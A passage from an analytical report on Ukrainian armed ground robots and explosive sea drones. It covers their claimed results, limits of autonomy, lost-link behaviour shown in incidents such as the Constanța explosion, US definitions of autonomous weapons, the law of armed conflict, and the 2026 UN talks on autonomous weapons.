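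NC-13's own count supports this. According to Tucha, the unit carried out more than 60 assault and special operations and 103 sabotage missions over nine months. That is about four a week for what is probably the army's most experienced unit in this work. An unnamed source in the unit had claimed over 100 attacks by April 2026, in the South China Morning Post's *Ukraine robot combat unit says it launched over 100 attacks*. At about the same time, Zinkevych gave a figure of more than 50 operations like the one in July 2025. He and the unnamed source were probably counting different things.

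The unit also claims to have saved 6,000 lives. Zinkevych said this is the number of people robots replaced on strike missions, since destroying a dugout can take up to eight soldiers or two explosive robots. But eight people for each of the unit's 400 or so strikes comes to only about 3,200. Most of those soldiers would presumably have survived, so even an accurate count of people replaced would overstate the number of lives saved.

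Deccan Herald's *The killer robots are changing the battlefields* gives a much higher figure of 2,900 operations by robots with explosives, guns or rockets in November 2025. This is hard to believe because Ukrainian units logged 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January, and the brigade keenest on robots used them mainly for supply. The figure more likely covers ground-robot missions of every kind. The article also reports that most armed robots last about 24 hours before their batteries die or the Russians destroy them, and soldiers then have to come forward to hold the ground or change the batteries.

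RAND argues that once they arrive, wheeled and tracked robots can't get past obstacles that infantry can climb, jump over or wade through. Reuters also found that robots can't clear a building or trench the way an infantry team can. A Ukrainian officer quoted by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five.

*Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that Russian drones defeated the largest reported robot assault, near Lyman in November 2026. Even if the Russian count of 28 robots is right, sending more at once doesn't prevent defeat if the defenders can see them coming and have enough drones.

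Although Zinkevych has every reason to promote his unit, he said of the infantry in dev.ua's *50% of our unit's fighters are former SZChshnyky* that "you won't completely replace them with robots." He argued that territory counts as Ukrainian where there are infantrymen. He predicts that technology will be able to take over up to 80 per cent of an infantryman's tasks, but much of what robots have taken over so far is supply runs and evacuations.

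RAND and Tencore therefore describe the situation in 2026 better than claims that robots are replacing soldiers. Robots have taken over particular tasks, such as approaching a dugout or manning a machine gun at a crossroads for a day, but they have not greatly reduced the number of people an assault needs. The Lyptsi attack required about three soldiers per drone before the infantry arrived. Nearly all of those soldiers could stay out of rifle range, which is still a large benefit for an army short of people.

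### Driving and firing without a person

No public source documents an armed Ukrainian ground robot that both drove itself to a position and fired without a human command. The closest candidate is the Droid TW 12.7. DevDroid says the robot can use AI to set its own course, and the company also makes the software that detects people. But Business Insider found it "still unclear" how much the robot can navigate or fight by itself, and the unit that made it famous steered it by radio.

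NC-13 doesn't seem to want the extra autonomy. In December 2025, Zinkevych called his unit "partly autonomy haters". He was happy for AI to help with aiming and watching a sector, but objected to strike robots making their own decisions or even driving themselves between points. In his view, a robot replaces only the soldier's hands. Other units may disagree, since the Lava regiment plans to try its self-driving system in combat missions.

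An unreported case is possible. Tencore kept quiet about the first combat mission of its self-driving kit, and a unit testing automatic fire against people would have more reason for secrecy. Still, the terrain makes a long self-driven attack difficult. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Noone that he expects Ukraine to solve full autonomy "at scale", but even drones with the latest machine vision struggle on churned-up ground.

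A robot that carries explosives would be easier to automate than one that carries a gun. A dugout, like a bridge, doesn't move, so a person could order the attack before the robot left, and the robot could in principle drive itself there and detonate. No unit has reported such an attack. In July 2025, it would probably have killed the two men who held up a cardboard sign to surrender.

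## What a vehicle does when it loses its operator

If NC-13's second robot had lost its link outside the dugout in July 2025, its operator could not have seen the cardboard sign through its camera. Whether the robot then exploded would have depended on a setting that someone chose before it left, without knowing what it would find. A broken link is the hardest test of whether self-steering stays separate from the decision to strike, because that earlier choice replaces the operator's.

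In the documented failures at sea, boats sank, self-destructed, came ashore or returned home. None of these accounts describes a boat completing its attack after losing its operator. But several boats ended up in places they were not meant to go, and one exploded in a Romanian port.

### Six possible responses

The software first needs a rule for when to treat a link as lost. Short gaps are common, and the Maguras' connection dropped repeatedly on the way to the *Ivan Khurs*. Reacting within seconds would have ended that mission early, but waiting ten minutes lets a boat at cruising speed travel nearly 7 km unwatched.

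At 78 km/h, a boat covers 1.3 km in a minute. If it loses its link 1 km from an anchored ship during the final run, and holds its last heading for a minute before reacting, it will probably hit the ship regardless of what the crew chose for it to do after that minute.

The table compares six responses. "Wait" here means pausing for a set time and then doing something else.

| Response | Supply robot | Gun carrier | One-way explosive robot | Explosive boat |
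|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Crew may recover the load, but drones can easily hit a standing robot | Firing ends, but Russian troops may take the gun | The attack ends, but a charge stays on the ground | The attack ends, but the boat drifts with its charge |
| Wait | Good for brief jamming, little use behind a hill | Same, if the robot has cover | Same, but the battery drains | Good for a network outage, but holding position uses fuel |
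| Return | Saves the robot and perhaps a casualty | Saves the gun for another day | Brings explosives towards Ukrainian troops, if the battery lasts | Brings explosives towards a friendly port, if the fuel lasts |
| Continue the route | Delivers the load | Reaches its position, but nobody can aim or fire | Gets closer to the target with nobody watching | May leave the jammed area, but nobody can see ships ahead |
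| Destroy itself | Wastes a cheap robot and could kill a casualty | Keeps the gun from the enemy, but endangers anyone nearby | Prevents capture, with the same danger | Prevents capture, but could happen near a ship or in a port |
| Continue to the target and attack | Does not apply | Software would have to choose people to shoot | Jamming cannot stop the attack, and neither can the crew | Same, with a risk of hitting the wrong ship |

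Crews can combine these responses. A supply robot might wait five minutes and then drive back, which is reasonable. An explosive boat has no equally good option, because unless it returns successfully, its large charge ends up somewhere without an operator.

### The same setting with food and with explosives

If a robot loses its link 4 km into a 6 km route and its crew has set it to "continue the mission", the software drives the last 2 km, which takes 20 minutes at 6 km/h. If the robot carries food, the soldiers at the other end unload it and may not notice that the link was lost.

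A robot carrying 30 kg of explosives, as a Targan does, might be set to detonate when it reaches its last waypoint, a Russian dugout. It would drive exactly the same way, but although a person chose the target, nobody could cancel the attack during the 20 minutes the robot drove without a link. It would explode even if the Russians tried to surrender or Ukrainian infantry had already taken the dugout.

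A crew could avoid this by having the robot stop at the dugout and wait for a command. That keeps the decision with a person but leaves 30 kg of explosives beside an enemy position for as long as the jamming lasts. A commander who mainly wants the dugout destroyed may not accept that.

Makers' statements can leave it unclear whether a robot that loses its operator can only keep driving or can also attack. Tencore's chief executive told Militarnyi that a robot with the AI Kit can "continue carrying out its mission regardless" after losing its signal. InternetUA lists fire support among the uses of Tencore's Termit, alongside supply and evacuation. But the chief executive spoke of distance covered and robots saved, not shots fired, so his remark is not evidence that an armed Termit can attack without its operator. A unit that put the kit on an armed robot would still need to know which parts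 of the mission the robot can continue without a signal.

### Starlink off Crimea in 2022

On the night of 16 September 2022, five Ukrainian sea drones, each carrying 108 kg of TNT, were heading for the frigate *Admiral Makarov* in Sevastopol. They lost their Starlink connection about 70 km from the ship, according to Kyiv Post's summary of a Ukrainska Pravda investigation.

The first widely reported explanation, from Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, was wrong. It said that Musk had disabled the network near Crimea and that the boats had "washed ashore harmlessly", as DW reported. Musk replied that SpaceX had never activated Starlink there and that he had refused an emergency request to do so. Fortune (2023) reports that Isaacson then wrote that the Ukrainians had mistakenly believed coverage reached Crimea, and a day later took responsibility for the error.

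Months later, participants still told Ukrainska Pravda that Musk had turned the terminals off, but from the control room a shutdown would have looked the same as reaching the edge of the coverage area. Isaacson's correction is more convincing because it contradicted his own book, although it also relies on what Musk told him. If it is right, the boats lost their link at a boundary that planners could have known about and prepared for.

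"Harmlessly" was not quite right either. Kyiv Post reports that some boats sank or self-destructed on the way, before the link failed, and that two of the remaining five came back. Culverwell (2024), summarising the same investigation for The Kyiv Independent, says the sinkings and self-destructions happened after the link failed. The order matters because the boats may have been set to self-destruct when they lost the link, but any that did so earlier more likely had a fault. At least one boat did reach the shore, since photographs of it near Sevastopol appeared that month.

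An autopilot could have attempted the last 70 km, since a moored frigate is almost as easy to find as a bridge. The trip would have taken about 1.7 hours at the later V5's cruising speed. Neither summary mentions a boat that went on, so the prototypes either had no setting to continue without an operator or could not carry it out. The two that returned may have been set to go home if they lost contact, but Kyiv Post describes efforts to bring them back, which could mean that the crew regained contact.

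### The outage of July 2025

Starlink failed worldwide on the evening of 24 July 2025. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, reported at 10:41 p.m. that it was down across the entire front, according to Polskie Radio. Ukrainska Pravda's *Starlink back online overnight* (2025) reported that service came back between about 00:35 and 01:05, and that Brovdi said units had carried out missions without live video during the outage. Another commander said his unit had postponed several missions.

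These remarks give a realistic length for an outage, 150 minutes, but don't show how any boat or ground robot was set to respond. In that time, a boat at cruising speed would travel about 100 km. A ground robot at 6 km/h would cover 15 km, which is longer than many supply routes.

Unlike jamming, a worldwide outage can also trigger the lost-link setting simultaneously on every vehicle that has no other connection. It doesn't affect GPS, so a boat could still hold its position or return home accurately. A boat set to wait three hours would have been back under control before the time ran out, but one set to destroy itself after an hour would have done so because of a network fault.

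### Four boats and a Romanian port

On the afternoon of 4 June 2026, the Ukrainian navy lost contact with four Sargan-3000 naval drones near Sevastopol. They were about 250 km from the Romanian coast and heading east, according to Ukraine's official reply to Romania, reported in *Ukraine confirms loss of control over four naval drones* (Marica, 2026). Ukraine suspected Russian electronic warfare and never regained contact.

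Around six the next morning, port staff in Constanța found one of the boats. Video showed it tangled in a floating pollution barrier, according to The Maritime Executive's *Mystery Surrounds Drone Explosion in Port of Constanta* (2026). It exploded at about 10:30, some 500 metres from an oil terminal. MarineLink's *Maritime Drone Self-Detonates in Constanta Port* (2026) reported that the authorities had evacuated the port and nobody was hurt. The other three also self-detonated, one offshore while the coast guard watched and two about 145 km east of Constanța, according to Romania Insider's *Maritime drone explodes in Romania's Constanța Port, no injuries reported* (2026).

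The boat's engine was almost certainly on for much of the way, although the navy said the boat had "drifted" towards Romania (Romanenko, 2026, *Ukrainian Navy issues statement on drone incident in Romania*). It covered at least 250 km in 12 to 18 hours, depending on when in the afternoon the link failed, which is an average of 14 to 21 km/h. Even a strong current in the Black Sea runs at only a few kilometres an hour.

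Something had also turned an eastbound boat west. It may have been trying to return to Ukraine, whose coast begins a little over 100 km north of Constanța. A boat with a jammed or faked satellite position could miss its destination by that much. *Explosion of Ukrainian naval drone in Romania's Constanța port triggers fresh tensions* (Ernst, 2026) includes another possible explanation. The Romanian outlet Spotmedia claimed that the boats had been pursuing a tanker from a terminal just north of Constanța, which would mean that they were never going east. Romania's president called such reports speculation.

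A timer seems to have caused the explosions. The barrier could have set off the boat in the port, but according to Ernst, a merchant ship about 145 km away reported two more explosions only 17 minutes later. If a timer started when the link failed, it ran for roughly 16 to 23 hours. The Ukrainian navy seems to have known that the boats could self-destruct, because at 9:54 it warned the Romanian navy of the danger if they did, according to AGERPRES (2026), the Romanian state news agency. By then, almost 16 hours had passed since the loss, and possibly more. Romania had learned at about 6:20 that the boats were missing, but only after its own officials asked.

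A timer keeps a boat out of Russian hands, but it doesn't account for where the boat is when time runs out. Romania therefore asked Ukraine to make lost boats explode before they reach Romanian territorial waters. In July, Romania's foreign minister said the two countries were discussing a protocol under which Ukraine would programme the boats to do this and warn Romania of any loss (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania in talks with Ukraine to prevent further drone-related incidents*). Public statements about an armed vehicle's lost-link settings are rarely this specific, although this one came from Romania rather than Ukraine.

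Such a boundary works only if the boat can determine its position. The jamming that cuts the link may also block or fake satellite navigation signals, and the boat could then reach a port while its computed position was still far out at sea. A shorter timer would help as a backup. At the V5's cruising speed, a boat 250 km from the coast could reach it in about six hours, so a timer of 16 hours or more is much too long.

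### Boats that turn up adrift or ashore

SBU General Lukashevych said the 2025 Sea Baby has "multilayered self-destruct systems" to prevent capture, according to *Ukraine reveals ‘sea baby’ drones that could change the war with Russia* (Lukatsky and Gatopoulos, 2025). The Russians could study a captured boat to learn how to disrupt its communications. In November 2023, Russian Telegram channels reported that Russian forces had obtained an intact Magura V5 in western Crimea.

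That report appears in The War Zone's *Explosive-Packed Ukrainian Drone Boat Found 900 Miles Away In Turkey* (2025), which is mainly about a Magura that fishermen towed into a port near Trabzon in September 2025. The boat still had its explosives, and one of its satellite antennas was on a broken mast. Damage may therefore have cut part of its link. It had neither gone home nor destroyed itself, which counts against Root Nation's claim that the V5 returns automatically after losing contact, or at least against relying on that function. (Observers disagreed about whether this boat was a V5 or a V7.)

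Romania found another boat in December 2025, drifting about 36 nautical miles from Constanța. Navy divers identified it as a Sea Baby and blew it up, according to The Maritime Executive's *Romania Destroys Sea Baby Drone Spotted in the Black Sea*. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's Security Service denies Romania’s claim regarding Sea Baby drone* (2025) reported that the SBU denied losing any Sea Babies. If the divers were right, either the boat's self-destruct systems had failed or it was an older boat without them.

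The Romanian Ministry of National Defence announced that on 20 August 2026 a Romanian F-16 fired its cannon at a small sea drone drifting near a gas platform, about 80 nautical miles from Constanța. The ministry did not say whose drone it was. Even if it was Ukrainian, the rule under discussion in July would not have prevented this, because the rule covered only territorial waters, which extend 12 nautical miles from the coast.

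The most detailed claims about what a sea drone is set to do when it loses its link concern a boat that fishermen found in a cove on the Greek island of Lefkada on 7 May 2026. Greece says the boat is Ukrainian, which Kyiv denies. A Greek television report, relayed by To Vima, said that a Magura V5 that loses its link to its operator heads for a hiding place its crew chose in advance, and that it destroys itself if it also loses GPS. Investigators reportedly believed the cove was one of these hiding places.

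The rest of the evidence fits this poorly. According to an earlier report in To Vima, fishermen saw the boat moving in circles, it still had power ten hours after they found it, and its explosive trigger was not active. The boat could have been circling to hold position around a waypoint, or because its rudder was stuck. *Greek probe finds suspected Ukrainian sea drone lost course after malfunction* (Souliotis and Maltezou, 2026) cites a security source who said the boat had probably lost its orientation through a technical fault. If so, it reached the cove by accident, and the reported self-destruct rule either did not exist or did not work.

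News reports cover intact boats found in fishing ports but rarely those that sink, get home or blow up far from anyone, so these finds don't establish that self-destruction usually fails.

### Does jamming push designers towards autonomous attacks?

Jamming gives designers a strong reason to automate the attack. Defenders can put jammers around the ship or bridge they want to protect, so the link is most likely to fail at the end of the mission, when the operator is most useful. If the vehicle can continue the attack without the link, defenders have to physically stop it rather than rely on jamming. Once one side has such weapons, the other has a reason to copy them.

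RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025) quotes the naval analyst Sidharth Kaushal as saying that a sea drone's antennas let its operators guide the boat and watch video to classify targets. An autopilot can take over the steering fairly easily, but a boat hunting ships without a link also needs software to classify targets.

The main counterargument is that engineers can strengthen the link instead, which keeps a person in charge of the attack. After the 2022 failure, the Magura's developers added backup channels, and by early 2024 operators were steering boats into moving warships. After the 2025 outage, Brovdi called for more varied communications, and Oleksandr Dmitriev, who founded a system that collects drone video, wanted local networks that work without the internet, according to Newswav's *Ukraine says Starlink's huge global outage hit military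 communications*. The Lowy Institute reports that crews on land still need radio backups and airborne relays alongside Starlink.

But backups can also fail. The boat in Constanța had a Starlink terminal and rows of antennas, and the navy still lost it and three others on the same afternoon. Russia can also improve its jammers, so a link that works now may fail within a year.

Losing the link matters less if a robot can drive itself home. This argument is convincing for supply robots, which have nothing to attack, and for gun carriers, which can fight again later. Better navigation software therefore does not have to lead to autonomous attacks.

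The financial case for turning back is much less convincing for a one-way boat. UNITED24 priced a boat and its control station at 250,000 dollars in 2022. If the target ship is worth 10 million dollars, a 2.5 per cent chance of sinking it is worth as much as getting the boat back for certain. Most commanders would expect better odds against a moored ship, so continuing is the better choice on financial grounds alone.

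This calculation leaves out the harm from hitting the wrong ship, which could be enormous. Ukraine depends on merchant ships in the same sea and on neighbours such as Romania, where one stray boat closed a port that Ukraine uses to export grain. This risk is a good reason not to let a boat search for ships without its operator, but a weaker reason to stop it from continuing to a naval pier or a military bridge, where the target stays in place and the main danger is to civilians who arrive after launch.

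Jamming therefore creates the strongest pressure for autonomy in one-way vehicles sent against fixed targets, where attacking without an operator takes the least new technology. An existing autopilot and a different lost-link setting could be enough, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice the change until a link failed.

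## Rules on who may decide to use force

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. A crew that set its boat to continue to a naval pier after losing the control link would therefore break no rule written for such weapons, though the general law of armed conflict would still apply to whoever launched the boat. Ukraine has warned about weapons that operate without people, but its public statements are positions and pledges rather than rules for crews. In November 2026, UN talks on a rule for autonomous weapons ended with an agreement to continue them until 2028.

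### What Ukraine has said

Ukraine's fullest statement is its 2025 submission to the UN on military AI. Ukraine listed an arms race leading to "fully autonomous weapon systems operating without human intervention" among the risks to peace. It also warned that people could lose control of critical military processes if they relied too much on AI, and that weapons with poor target identification could kill more civilians. Ukraine did not commit in the submission to having a person approve every strike.

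Ukraine has endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in 2023. States that endorse the declaration agree to use military AI within a responsible human chain of command and to have safeguards, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding.

Ukraine has said less in the UN's disarmament meetings. In a statement on conventional weapons on 24 October 2025, Ukraine (2025) aligned itself with the European Union and supported the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, but did not mention those weapons. It did not speak at a preparatory session on the subject in September 2026 either. The government declined to comment for KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*, which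 reported that Ukraine had used semi-autonomous drones.

Officers have been more open, but in December 2025 Zinkevych and Thirteen were giving their own opinions on machines choosing targets, and their superiors could overrule them. The Lava regiment's trial of self-driving in combat missions, reported in autumn 2026, is only a plan. The defence ministry's August 2026 announcement of rifle turrets describes a product and doesn't limit what later versions may do.

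Armies usually keep their rules of engagement secret, so Ukrainian crews may well work under stricter limits than this section suggests. They must certainly follow the treaties Ukraine has joined, above all Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions.

### The Pentagon's definitions

The US Defense Department has published the definitions that people quote most often, in Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The directive binds only the Pentagon, but it is useful for Ukraine's vehicles because it sorts weapons by who selects the target:

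- An **autonomous weapon system**, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.
- An **operator-supervised** one can do the same, but an operator can step in and stop it. It still counts as autonomous.
- A **semi-autonomous weapon system** engages only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track possible targets, suggest them to the operator, and guide the weapon onto the chosen one.

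The directive does not cover unarmed platforms or munitions that an operator guides by hand. It does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires senior officials to approve most of them.

| Vehicle | Who steers | Who selects the target | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat steered by hand into a ship | A person | A person | Not autonomous, and probably outside the directive |
| Boat sent to fixed coordinates | Software | A person, before launch | Semi-autonomous |
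| Gun mount that proposes targets | Usually a person | A person, from the software's suggestions | Semi-autonomous |
| Self-driving supply robot | Software | Nobody, as there is no target | Outside the directive |

None of the four is an autonomous weapon, although software does all the steering in two of them. A gun bolted to a roof is an autonomous weapon if it picks out drones and shoots them down by itself. Putting a gun on the supply robot would bring the robot under the directive, and its category would depend on how the gun selects targets, however well the robot drives.

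The second case is clear only if the target does not move, like the Crimean Bridge. The boat might also carry software that looks for a ship near its last waypoint. The directive treats weapons that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if crews use them in a way that makes the seeker likely to find only the selected target. An attack on a frigate alone at a pier might meet that condition, but an attack on a ship in a busy shipping lane would not.

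Changing one setting could turn the gun mount from a semi-autonomous weapon, which waits for the operator's approval to fire, into an autonomous one, which fires unless the operator objects. The operator may be looking at the same screen in both cases. The definitions also don't account for how much thought goes into an approval, so the gun still counts as semi-autonomous if the operator accepts every suggestion without checking.

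The UN expert group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), similarly defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon can still qualify if a person has set the parameters of the target. A boat programmed to hit any large grey ship in a certain area would therefore count, and Thirteen's future drone sounds similar. A boat on a preset course to a bridge probably would not count, because it does not identify a target.

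Just Security argued in July 2026 that people routinely use these categories interchangeably for any weapon that runs without constant human control. The definitions above date from January 2023 and may change. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that.

### Duties of the person who launches an attack

Using a semi-autonomous weapon can still be unlawful. The law of armed conflict places three main duties on the people who plan and launch an attack.

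*Distinction* means attacking only fighters and military objectives. A merchant ship is normally civilian, and becomes a lawful target only if it contributes to the enemy's military action in certain ways. Soldiers who are clearly surrendering, like the two men with the cardboard sign, are also protected.

*Proportionality* means not attacking if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law gives no formula for comparing the two, so the judgement depends on the particular target and time.

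The rule of *precautions* requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

Additional Protocol I sets out these duties for attacks that affect civilians on land. The customary law of naval warfare imposes much the same duties for attacks between ships. They fall on states and individuals, not machines, as the chair of the UN expert group told Reuters (ThePrint). The US directive similarly requires commanders who authorise such weapons to use them with appropriate care and within the law of war (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

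An operator who steers the vehicle until impact can keep making these judgements nearly to the end, as the crews chasing the *Sergey Kotov* between civilian vessels had to. If the vehicle follows a preset course without a link, someone has to make all of them before launch.

### When the last check is ten hours old

On land, a planner can often predict roughly who will be near a target, because buildings stay in place and trains have timetables. This is harder at sea, because civilian ships move and fishing boats follow the fish.

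If one merchant ship an hour passes a target at 12 knots (22 km/h), and anyone within 500 metres of the explosion is in danger, each ship spends about 2.7 minutes in the danger zone. There is therefore a 4 to 5 per cent chance that a ship is there at any given moment. Checking the area at launch barely reduces this risk, because after a 9.8-hour crossing, a ship in the danger zone would have been about 220 km away when the crew looked. A check five minutes before impact is far more useful, because any ship that could be in danger is already within about 2.5 km of the target.

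The military advantage can also disappear during the crossing. A warship may leave its pier, or the defenders may tie up a civilian vessel beside it.

A long gap is not unlawful in itself. The legal test is what the attackers could reasonably have known at the time, and an attack in a closed naval harbour at night involves far less risk than one in a shipping lane. Much also depends on which checks were feasible. A crew that had a working link and didn't look would have a poor defence. If jamming had cut the link, an investigator would ask whether it was reasonable to launch the boat with a setting that let it attack when the crew couldn't see.

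The law sets no maximum age for the information. The Pentagon's directive comes closer to a practical limit. It requires weapons to complete an engagement within the time and area their commanders intended, and otherwise to stop or get further input from an operator.

Under a Hague convention of 1907, a torpedo must become harmless if it misses, and a drifting contact mine must become harmless within an hour of its user losing control of it. It is debatable whether the convention covers explosive boats, since nobody had boats like these in mind in 1907. If the mine rule did apply, the boats lost off Sevastopol in June 2026 would clearly have failed to meet it, because they were still dangerous about 16 hours or more after contact was lost.

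### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

UN talks on autonomous weapons have run for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible instrument, including a definition and a requirement for control and human judgement.

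The experts dropped a good deal of text to reach consensus. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the following week's preparatory session, Brazil regretted the loss of references to reliability, predictability and traceability. Norway said the text had also lost a requirement for a person to authorise material changes to mission and target parameters. That requirement would have mattered for a sea drone that chooses a new target after launch.

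The review conference met in Geneva in November to decide the next steps. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the text grew steadily weaker over the week. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to the negotiation and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

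Løvold clearly favours a treaty and also blames the United States, but the detailed account of the last night is mostly about Russia. The result is a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal force remains unsettled. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks will continue until 2028. Any member can still block a binding rule, and neither Ukraine nor Russia has taken on a new duty.

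### Should a rule require human control?

Supporters of a rule object first on moral grounds. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in 2025 that machines with the power to take lives without human control are "morally repugnant" and should be illegal. Most governments want at least to move towards rules. In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a resolution that looked ahead to negotiations, by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions.

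Accountability is the more practical argument. Human Rights Watch (2025) argues that it is difficult to hold an operator criminally liable for the unpredictable actions of a machine they can't understand. This is convincing for a weapon that picks its own targets, but much weaker for a boat on a preset course, because somebody entered the coordinates.

The Red Cross paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (ICRC, 2026) makes a better argument about a boat with a preset target. It warns that users of autonomous weapons likely won't know who or what will be struck, or when and where. The crew of such a boat knows what it will strike, where, and roughly when, but not who else will be there.

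Russia replied in the September session that existing law applies in full and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to choose the form. Russia is right that existing law applies, but a crew can't tell from the phrase "everything feasible" whether a ten-hour-old check is good enough, and two navies could answer differently in good faith. Austria warned at the same session about many national interpretations. A specific rule could limit how long a weapon may run unwatched, or require a working link where civilian ships are likely.

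Agreed wording can still leave unclear how much control a person must have. According to a separate United Nations transcript, Turkey told the experts that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and need not mean constant direct control. On that reading, choosing the target at launch could be enough to meet the requirement.

Some opponents, including Israel in 2024, have also argued that such weapons may serve humanitarian as well as military ends. Software that breaks off an attack when it recognises a trawler would be a good example. A rule requiring human control need not forbid such software, because people would still choose the target and the software could only call off the attack.

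For Ukraine, the most serious objection is Singapore's, that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that build these weapons. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, finds the great powers reluctant to accept any limits. According to Future of Life Institute data that KSL cites, Russia has already sent into Ukraine some 3,000 Veter drones that can detect and engage targets autonomously. If Ukraine joined a strict treaty and Russia did not, Ukraine would give up one way to counter jamming while Russia kept it.

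A narrower rule would restrict Ukraine less. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, which would rule out a robot that shoots soldiers by itself but need not affect a boat sent to a pier or a bridge. Enforcing the ban would still be difficult, because a robot that waits for approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't. Investigators would need a record of what the software detected and who approved the shot, but the experts removed traceability, among other things, in September.
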